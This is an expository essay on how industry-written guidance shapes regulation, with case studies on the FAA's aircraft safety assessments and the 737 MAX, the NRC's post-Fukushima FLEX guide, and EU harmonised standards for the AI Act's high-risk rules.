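The FAA took 22 years to adopt a final version, but manufacturers used the draft in the meantime with its permission. Under a January 2001 policy, they could cite the committee's unadopted recommendations when asking for an exemption or a finding of "equivalent level of safety", in which the FAA accepts that a design is as safe as one that follows the letter of the rule. The FAA described use of the Arsenal draft as "current practice" in the preamble to its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). In 2022 it said it had been applying most of the proposed criteria through equivalent-safety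 findings for 15 years, so the documented use is somewhat shorter than the draft's age.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acted much faster, putting the working group's recommendations into its first certification standards for large aircraft in October 2003. American manufacturers that wanted European approval had to meet those standards or negotiate an alternative, whatever the FAA's own rule required. In 2024 the FAA reported that its new rule would cost manufacturers almost nothing, because most if not all of it was "already in effect owing to industry practice", equivalent-safety findings or special conditions for particular designs.

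As in US harassment law, official recognition came after the practice had spread. But in aviation the Arsenal draft was stricter than the official text, and a manufacturer had to ask the FAA each time it wanted to depart from the rule, whereas an employer needed nobody's approval for its complaint procedure.

The ban on single failures was "inadvertently removed" from the general rule in 1970, according to a footnote in the FAA's 2024 preamble. Manufacturers, encouraged by the circulars, kept observing it for the 54 years until the FAA restored it, so during that time a compliance convention protected passengers better than the regulation's wording did.

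### What the 2024 rule settled, and what it left to guidance

The new rule's main addition deals with latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, the device that helps an aircraft brake after landing. A short circuit then deployed the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. Fleet-wide averages don't show this sort of danger, because a pair of failures may be extremely rare across the fleet while one aircraft flies for months with the first failure already present.

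When two failures, one of them latent, are enough to cause a catastrophe, the rule now requires manufacturers to eliminate the combination if practical. If they can't, the probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000, and the probability of the other failure must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. A design must do better than at least one of these limits, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the combination must still meet 10⁻⁹.

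The FAA had proposed a broader version, which would normally have applied the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that was impractical to eliminate. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that this would be burdensome for faults that could cause harm only in combination with several others. Brazilian and Canadian regulators wanted the rule to match Europe's, which had no such limit. The FAA moved the figure into the circular as one acceptable method.

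The FAA also gave way on how many deaths the category "hazardous" allows. The category covers fatal injuries to a "small number" of people, and the FAA had proposed a note defining this as one. Airbus, Boeing and others called the definition too restrictive. The FAA dropped it, observing that manufacturers had historically interpreted the term differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and said it would continue to accept this practice. Canada's regulator had argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because that would conflict with "industry standards and practice".

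The FAA declined a request from Boeing and two trade associations to narrow the rule to equipment whose function is necessary for safe operation, because the narrower rule would have excluded systems whose failure could still affect safety. All the comments and the FAA's replies are on the record, unlike most of the bargaining that produces a compliance convention. However, formal consultation on the rule began only in December 2022, when the criteria had already been in use for 15 years.

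### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Even with the rule, the circular and the industry documents, someone must decide whether a particular aircraft complies. The FAA delegates many of these decisions to employees of the manufacturer. An engineer paid by Boeing may review a colleague's safety assessment and find, on the FAA's behalf, that it meets the regulations.

The consequences were debated publicly after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Fortune (2020) reported that in each crash a single failed sensor triggered MCAS erroneously, and that the software kept pushing the nose down.

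The FAA commissioned a review by a panel with members from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in October 2019. It concluded that the FAA couldn't have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because the agency knew too little about what the system did and had only "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted in Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019), so FAA specialists who read every page might still have missed how the parts worked together.

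There were also too few of those specialists, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. The article also reports evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes. Delegation had given the decision to people who understood the aircraft but worked for a company with a strong interest in the outcome.

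### Four seconds

Boeing's classification of an MCAS failure depended heavily on the pilots, who would have to recognise and counteract a mistaken activation. The 1988 circular's paragraph on crew action gives no number of seconds, only the test of whether the crew can act in the time available. But the House Transportation Committee (2020), whose Democratic majority investigated the crashes, reported that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such an activation within four seconds.

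Boeing eventually determined that pilots could react in four seconds or less. This helped put the failure in the "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The general limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one. If the failure had been classified as catastrophic, the convention against single failures would also have applied, raising an obvious objection to letting one sensor trigger the system.

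Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation, and described the condition as "catastrophic". In an email that November, quoted by Fortune, a Boeing employee told a colleague that "the reaction time was long". Six internal reports over several years noted the result, according to CBS News, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

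A safety assessment that counts on pilots to respond in time has to show that they can be relied on to do so. A professional test pilot responding six seconds too late is strong evidence that they can't, although one slow response in an early simulator session doesn't show how quickly most pilots would react. Airline pilots were at a further disadvantage because most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing later gave the software more power over the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the nose's angle, and allowed it to operate in more flight conditions. Aviation Week reports that Boeing didn't re-run its safety assessments on the updated software.

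At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the ten-second result. In a passage quoted by AirInsight, the committee said it found no evidence that any of them passed it on. In 2013 another such representative had agreed to a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function". Boeing feared that emphasising it would raise costs and make certification and pilot training more demanding.

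The committee's account suggests that concealment was only part of the problem. It called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" but accepted that the company "was not required to share this information", as Business Jet Traveler quotes it. The guidance supplied an assumption that suited Boeing, and no rule required the company to give the regulator its evidence against that assumption. "It was compliant and people died", said Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complaining that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification compliant (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

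The FAA deferred more completely here than judges did in most of the employment cases. A judge who accepted an employer's policy without examining it could at least have asked to see it, whereas the FAA accepted a figure for pilots' reactions without knowing that a test of those reactions existed.

### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 requires a manufacturer modifying an existing airliner type to assess the safety of each significant design change at the level of the whole aircraft, using "realistic pilot response times". The manufacturer must update the assessment when it makes further significant changes, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. These requirements closely correspond to what went wrong with MCAS.

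The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. It can still delegate findings on critical design features, but generally only after it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them, which are the kind of assumption that Boeing's representatives had left unchallenged.

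The statute doesn't define a realistic response time, so that is again left to guidance. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, confirm their conclusions in a simulator if necessary, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. This is much more demanding than the corresponding passage of 1988. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew error, and if a design passes these checks, its manufacturer may still assume in its analysis that the pilots respond successfully. Section 126 of the Act requires research into how pilots respond to failures, and the FAA has said it may use that research to update its guidance.

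The 2024 rule also removed from the regulation a requirement that manufacturers consider the crew's warning cues, the corrective action needed and the ability to detect faults. The FAA moved this list to the circular and expanded the advice, arguing that the list was incomplete and that methods belong in guidance. It counted the change as a benefit because it gave manufacturers "greater flexibility".

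### The case for the system

The accident record is the best argument for this way of regulating. Fatal accidents per flight on large jets have fallen more than tenfold since the 1960s, while aircraft have come to depend on far more software and electronics. The FAA cites the record as its reason for keeping the Concorde numbers, saying that the safety manufacturers have achieved in service with these methods "continues to be acceptable". Better engines, training and air traffic control also account for much of the improvement, so the record can't show that 10⁻⁹ was the right figure. But it does make it hard to argue that compliance must be merely symbolic when an industry has this much influence over its own standards.

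The other argument is expertise. An engineer who has spent a decade on one manufacturer's flight controls will usually understand them better than a government reviewer who sees them for a few months. Without industry committees, the FAA would have to write its own manual on software testing, and it would probably write a worse one. The FAA's shortage of specialists on the MAX both supports and limits this argument, because a regulator with too few experts has to rely on the manufacturer's but also has trouble noticing when they are wrong.

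Crashes eventually lead to corrections in the standards, but the general rules can take decades to change. After the Lauda Air accident, the authorities ordered a third lock for the thrust reverser, so that a similar accident would need three failures instead of two. The general requirement covering such pairs of failures came 33 years after the crash. In response to the 1994 crash of a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended in 1999 that aircraft be able to land safely with a jammed flight control unless the jam was extremely improbable. The FAA addressed the recommendation in the 2024 rule.

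The record is also least informative about new features. When the FAA approved the MAX in 2017, airlines had been flying 737s for almost half a century, but no earlier version had carried MCAS.

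## Nuclear power after Fukushima: an industry guide that the regulator endorsed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is better placed to challenge the companies it regulates than the FAA was with the 737 MAX. It normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site and employs its own specialists in earthquakes, floods and reactor systems. After the Fukushima accident, the nuclear industry wrote the guide that explained what an open-ended duty required in practice. The NRC had the staff to check that guide, reject it or have it rewritten.

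### "Adequate capacity" and "reasonable protection"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan from the grid. Its emergency generators started, but about 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and left five of its six reactors without alternating-current power. Operators lost the ability to cool the fuel in Unit 1 after several hours, in Unit 3 after about 36 hours and in Unit 2 after about 70 hours. At Units 2 and 3 there was time to bring in a portable pump if one had been ready.

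The tsunami exceeded the plant's "design basis", the set of events that a plant's owner must design it to withstand. A year later, on 12 March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond their own design bases. The *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), known as EA-12-049, requires plants to be able to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel pool, and keep the containment building working, even if they lose all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. They must do this first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment kept on site, and finally with outside help that can continue indefinitely.

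The order requires "adequate capacity" to deal with all the reactors on a site at once, and "reasonable protection" of the equipment from external events. It doesn't specify a number of pumps or a flood height. The NRC declared the measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. Under its backfit rule, which limits new demands on existing plants, the agency doesn't have to justify such measures by their cost.

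The industry was involved before the NRC issued the order. In December 2011 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), sent the NRC a proposal called FLEX, for "diverse and flexible" ways of coping, and industry representatives described it at public meetings. The NRC acknowledges in the order that "stakeholder input" led its staff towards "a more performance-based approach" than its own post-Fukushima task force had envisaged. Such an approach sets outcomes and leaves the means open, so the industry probably helped create the gap that its guide later filled.

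### One set for each reactor, and a spare

In *Transmittal of NEI 12-06, Rev. 0*, the letter submitting NEI's guide, Bauer (2012) describes the association as responsible for "unified nuclear industry policy". Its members include every utility licensed to operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, so a utility that rejected the guide would have been rejecting its own association's policy.

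The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) defines "adequate capacity" as a number of equipment sets. A site with N reactors should have N+1 sets of the portable equipment that directly supports cooling and containment. A site with two reactors would normally need three pumps, three sets of power supplies and three sets of hoses and cables. Instead of three pumps, it can have two that are each large enough for both reactors. If a plant has two separate ways of doing the same job, the equipment for each needs no spare.

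"Reasonable protection" becomes a choice of storage arrangements, which differ by hazard.

| Hazard | Where a plant may keep the equipment |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | In a structure that meets the plant's design basis; in a building that meets a general construction standard; or outdoors, if nothing nearby could fall on it |
| Flood | Above the level in the site's most recent flood analysis; in a flood-proof structure; or lower down, if staff would have time to move it |
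| Tornado | In a structure that meets the plant's design basis; in buildings designed for tornado winds; or in places far enough apart that one tornado would leave N sets usable |

The spare set matters most in a tornado. A site with one reactor can keep its two sets in two ordinary sheds, because a tornado that destroys one shed leaves the other set usable. If a site with two reactors divided its three sets between two such sheds, a tornado could destroy two sets at once and leave only one for both reactors. The site therefore needs a third shed or a stronger building. The guide recommends placing the stores north and south of each other where possible, because tornadoes generally travel from the west or west-southwest.

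### What the NRC changed

NEI submitted two versions of the guide in May 2012. On 31 May the NRC staff published a draft endorsement containing "exceptions" and "clarifications" to NEI's text. NEI adopted many of these in a revision on 3 July and many of the remaining ones on 3 August. The NRC's final endorsement of 29 August, *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012), still contained clarifications but no exceptions.

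The Nuclear Energy Institute had already included the N+1 count in its May draft, and the NRC left it unchanged, which isn't surprising, since the order doesn't mention a spare and the industry was offering one. The storage options also survived largely intact, with one useful addition for floods. The May draft based the storage height on the site's most recent flood analysis. The August version added that the height should also be informed by analyses for new reactors proposed at the site or for neighbouring licensed sites, since a newer calculation might show a higher flood than the plant's own.

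For two types of containment, NEI also added provisions for backup power to hydrogen igniters, which burn off hydrogen before enough collects to threaten the containment building. Both additions probably answered NRC objections, although other reviewers could have suggested them to NEI.

The final endorsement contains eleven "staff positions" on parts of the guide. On storage, the NRC wrote that equipment must be able to work after the event "without loss of capability", then accepted NEI's method without clarification. It attached clarifications to only two positions. In one, it told plants to keep an up-to-date estimate of how long they can manage on installed equipment alone. The other, on equipment quality, made compliance easier, if anything. No standard existed for pumps and generators used in this way, so the NRC allowed plants to rely on standards for similar emergency equipment,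 such as firefighting gear.

In another of the positions, the NRC accepted the guide's method of evaluating external hazards but recognised that it "does not purport to compute beyond-design-basis hazard levels", a remark that mattered more later. Plants had to prepare for a flood larger than the one in their design basis, but neither the NRC nor the industry had said how much larger.

The NRC was firmer that same summer with another NEI guide, on instruments that measure the water level in spent fuel pools. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Submittal of NEI 12-02, Revision 1* (2012) presents a new version clarified in response to NRC exceptions. The NRC endorsed that version five days later, still "with exceptions and clarifications", in *Compliance with Order EA-12-051, Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012).

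The NRC's staff examined NEI's text and obtained changes, so the NRC didn't defer to NEI in the way that many judges deferred to employers' complaint procedures. Most of the changes came before the final version, which makes them hard to see. But the staff were editing the industry's solution and never published a competing one. Outsiders had even less influence. The NRC received seven comments on its draft, and the comment period closed on 7 July, before NEI had finished rewriting the guide.

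### A voluntary guide with a deadline attached

The endorsement made NEI 12-06 an acceptable means of compliance, much like the methods in the FAA's advisory circulars. A plant could use another method, but Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC finalizes guidance for post Fukushima requirements* reported that it would have to seek the NRC's approval. The NRC promised to judge such proposals case by case.

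The timetable made it unattractive for a plant to use its own method. Operating plants had to submit a full plan by 28 February 2013, six months after the endorsement, and report progress every six months. They then had to finish within two refuelling cycles or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. A plant with its own method also had to persuade the NRC to accept it while the deadline approached.

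NEI kept control of the wording after 2012, subject to further NRC endorsements. Small gaps came to light as plants applied the guide. Much of the detail in an interpretive text comes from filling such gaps, and few people outside the industry would see it happen. In one entry in the *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form*, for example, somebody asked what a plant should do if the connection point for a portable pump or generator was out of service for more than 90 days. The proposed answer was to start restoring the capability within 24 hours and have substitute measures in place within 72, with a new paragraph to follow in the guide's next revision.

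The NRC could also prompt revisions. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 12-06 (Rev 3)* (2016) changed its tables on spraying water into spent fuel pools to match revised NRC guidance. But an operator could resist a later change if the NRC had already accepted its plan. In *Comments on NRC's JLD-ISG-2012-01 Draft Revision 1*, Kovarik argued on behalf of a plant operator that some licensees had already provided an "acceptable alternative" to the revised requirements.

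### Buying equipment before the guidance

The industry chose much of its equipment before the NRC had said what it would accept. Nuclear Engineering International reported that companies were due to order a first batch of 300 items, including pumps, air compressors and generators, by the end of March 2012. Planning for this purchase must have begun before the NRC's order of 12 March, and the NRC's draft endorsement did not come for another two months. The companies were to order a second batch later in the year, after finishing their calculations for each site.

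The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, objected that these purchases would shape the requirement. Once utilities had bought several hundred pumps and generators, a regulator that demanded something different would be telling them to throw the equipment away and would delay protection that was nearly ready.

The industry said it moved early to save time. NEI promised in the title of its December 2011 letter to expedite the lessons of Fukushima, and this was a reasonable aim. Even equipment ordered in March 2012 wouldn't all arrive until 2013. Waiting for the final guidance would have added another five months, during which the risk of a severe flood or earthquake would have been the same.

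Both arguments can be right. The NRC's clarification on equipment quality is the sort of result the critics feared, because requiring specially qualified nuclear equipment could have made the first purchases useless. But the NRC might have accepted ordinary equipment anyway. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, it had ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, and in 2006 it endorsed an NEI guideline on how to do so. FLEX built on that programme.

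### Which flood counts

The order applied only to the licence holders it named, and the NRC also wanted a general regulation. In October 2011, according to Power Magazine, the commissioners told their staff to start writing rules. In August 2019 the NRC published *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, which created section 50.155 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.155). By then the plants had done most of what the order required.

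The main dispute was over which flood and earthquake hazards the emergency strategies had to withstand, a question the guide had left open. In March 2012 the NRC had also told plants to recalculate these hazards using current methods and data. Many of the results were worse than what the plants had been designed for. The NRC staff's draft of the final rule would have required plants to make their emergency strategies work under the recalculated hazards.

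Cost doesn't seem to have been an overwhelming objection. In an analysis that included the recalculated hazards, the NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $128 million initially and $1.2 million a year after that. The initial cost works out to about $2 million for each of the industry's roughly sixty sites. The estimate assumed only a "reasonable level of protection", and the NRC warned that a higher level could cost substantially more.

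In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove the requirement. The final rule requires plants to reasonably protect the equipment against natural events as severe as those in their existing design basis. Suppose a plant was designed for a 5-metre flood, and its owner has since calculated that a 7-metre flood is possible. The staff's draft would have made the plant show that its strategy would work in a 7-metre flood. Under the final rule, the plant can store its portable generators at a height of 5.5 metres, where a 7-metre flood would disable them along with the installed generators they are supposed to replace.

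The two dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that plants would have to be ready only for outdated estimates of hazards, many of them calculated decades earlier, when scientists knew much less about earthquakes and floods. The majority answered that the recalculated hazards differed from site to site, and that the NRC should consider them plant by plant and impose new requirements only where the backfit rule justified them.

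Under the majority's approach, the NRC can still act against a particular plant. Many plants had also assessed their strategies against the new figures, and by 2016 NEI's guide had an appendix on how to do this for earthquakes. But a plant can more easily abandon an improvement it made voluntarily, and the NRC must build a separate case each time it wants to insist on one. The dissenters' basic point is also hard to answer, because the NRC had declared in 2012 that adequate protection required plants to cope with events beyond their design basis. That makes the design basis an odd limit for protecting the equipment.

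NEI's 2012 guide was arguably stricter on floods than the regulation that followed it, because it tied storage height to the most recent analysis. In aviation, the Arsenal draft had also been stricter than the official text, but the regulator eventually adopted the stricter version. The NRC's technical staff had the information and recommended using it, but a majority of the five commissioners, who are political appointees, decided not to.

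### The rule and the guide since 2019

The NRC updated its interim guidance in *JLD-ISG-2012-01, Revision 2* (2017). In 2019 it made its endorsement more permanent by issuing Regulatory Guide 1.226, which accepts the fourth revision of NEI 12-06, with clarifications, as a way to comply with section 50.155.

The rule was in force in this form in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and guidance, including section 50.155 and the regulatory guide that endorses the industry's text. He gave the agency nine months to propose the changes and 18 months, until November 2026, to make them final.

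## European product standards, and why the AI Act's high-risk rules had to wait for them

The NRC endorsed an industry guide to explain a single order, whereas the European Union relies on privately written standards throughout its product safety law, from toys to lifts. Since 1985, EU legislators have mostly limited themselves to "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it, and left European standards bodies to work out the details in harmonised standards. A product that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, which is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that doesn't follow them must show for itself that its product complies.

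The AI Act extends this method to high-risk AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models have no harmonised standard yet.

### From request to citation

The European Commission starts the process by asking one or more of three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards for particular legal requirements by a certain date. It described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Commission sent them its request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It left out ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. Corporate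 Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that this was because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. National bodies appoint its experts, who write the drafts in working groups. The groups decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important stakeholder group keeps opposing a substantial point. This doesn't require unanimity or a count of votes, so participants can gain influence by attending every meeting and maintaining their objections.

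A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Until then, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

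The Commission can therefore refuse a standard, but it can't rewrite one. It told the Ombudsman that it isn't "empowered to interfere in the drafting" of technical content, as long as the standards bodies follow the procedure and the content matches the law. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, who can't vote or take part in the drafting but can warn the committee about what the Commission will reject. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. These objections resemble the "exceptions" the NRC took to the nuclear industry's guide, but the NRC published its objections.

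### Two judgments about private texts with legal effects

A dispute over defective crushed rock required the EU Court of Justice to decide what kind of text a harmonised standard is. A building company, James Elliott Construction, had bought the rock for a youth centre in Dublin, but it contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The supplier's liability depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a document written by a private body.

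In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, because such a standard forms part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission requests the standard, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before citing it. The Court also limited the presumption of conformity that comes with meeting such a standard, holding that it didn't settle whether the rock sold in the case was good enough under Irish sales law.

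The judgment left the drafting with the standards bodies but made it harder for the Commission to treat citation as a formality. The Commission has since given its officials guidance on checking standards and revised its template for requests. It has also moved citations from the notices in the Official Journal to the part reserved for legislation. More careful checking probably slows the process.

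The second case was about free access to the standards, which CEN's members sell. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must have free access to the law that governs them.

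This gave the public more power to check standards but not to shape them. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has already cited. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions aren't law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. That reading may be correct, but it means the public gets free access only once the text is settled. Before then, an outsider's main chance to influence a standard is the public enquiry.

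### Looking for "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it gives no minimum. Accuracy is how often the system gets the answer right, and robustness is how well it copes with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. Providers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy level and how they measured it.

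Suppose a program sorts 1,000 job applicants into suitable and unsuitable, and 100 of them belong to an ethnic minority. It misclassifies 23 of those 100 and 27 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its error rate is 23% for the minority and 3% for everyone else. A technical committee can reasonably require the provider to test and report both rates, but whether a 23% error rate is "appropriate" is not a purely technical question.

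JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a broad "AI trustworthiness framework", along with logging, transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for volunteers, invited experts to help write the accuracy and robustness parts. The committee then divided the framework into several documents. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. DIN also lists a new Part 4 on accuracy and a new Part 5 on robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was originally due to apply. The committee seems to have moved the two subjects into projects of their own.

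The planned accuracy standard will contain "requirements, and guidance" and won't be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control can hardly set one minimum accuracy for all of them. It will more likely set out how providers should choose a measure, test the system and justify the result. The provider would then still decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. An aircraft manufacturer similarly proposes how severe a failure would be in a safety assessment, but the FAA has to agree, whereas an AI provider usually wouldn't need a regulator's agreement.

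Work on cybersecurity, the remaining part of Article 15, is further along. The draft standard, prEN 18282, is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Such criteria are closer to what an inspector would want. Security may also be easier to standardise, since people mostly agree that an attacker shouldn't be able to poison the training data.

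Article 15 may also focus on the wrong properties. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how well AI agents perform. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, so there may be no single output to mark right or wrong. They think robustness comes closest to capturing the problem but is hard to achieve in practice. Standards can also take years to write, so a committee could finish defining accuracy for CV screeners just as employers replace those tools with agents that also interview candidates.

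### Who writes the drafts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people said to be involved. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, 55% in all. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society.

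The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also overrepresent consultants, who, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, which seems too confident.

JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025 and got a different result. According to the Commission, the replies showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave neither the separate shares nor the number of replies, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. The two counts may be fairly close, since 45% of members in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures came from outside companies and consultancies,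 and a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one count and a consultant in the other.

The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, discussed transparency in their reply to the Ombudsman, which the Commission attached to its own, but gave no membership figures. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission defended industry's "central" role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

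Counting participants misses much of companies' influence, because national bodies hold the votes and a multinational can join the national committee in each country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who made similar points turned out to "all have the same line manager". On the British national committee, two of the 89 members came from civil society. Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation to represent them, but these organisations can't vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) described its formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

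Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a standards working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and that companies respond by offering their internal policies. The closer the standard is to a company's existing policy, the less the company has to change. A common compliance practice could gain a presumption of conformity this way without a court or regulator examining whether it works.

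However, industry lost the best-documented dispute in JTC 21. An expert on the committee said large technology companies pushed hard for it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a lender might weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting applicants against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own, going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted. The committee also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

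So the Commission's power to refuse matters, at least when it says early what it will refuse. But the fight delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies welcomed such delays, though they offered no direct proof.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was closed and unbalanced. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and require consultants to name their clients. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026.

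### The law waits for the standards

The committee's first deadline was April 2025. When it became clear that the standards would be late, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month most high-risk duties were due to apply. The Council of the EU then published a timeline that projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to use the standards.

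In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can publish the standard without a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will address any comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. This weakens the one stage open to everybody, because a good objection might not change the text that companies will follow. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

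The EU also changed the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied, and delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Legislators gave "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities, in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

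Legislators could have let Article 15 apply on time and left each provider to justify its own level of accuracy, because the Act didn't make the duties depend on the standards. That would have been hard on small companies, which can't easily pay for such an analysis, and some providers would also have needed an outside assessor. The provider of a biometric identification system, for example, can certify its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. These are decent reasons for waiting, but they also mean that the law was postponed because private committees, which had no authority to postpone it, were late with the standards.

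By December 2026 the Commission had cited one of the requested standards.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
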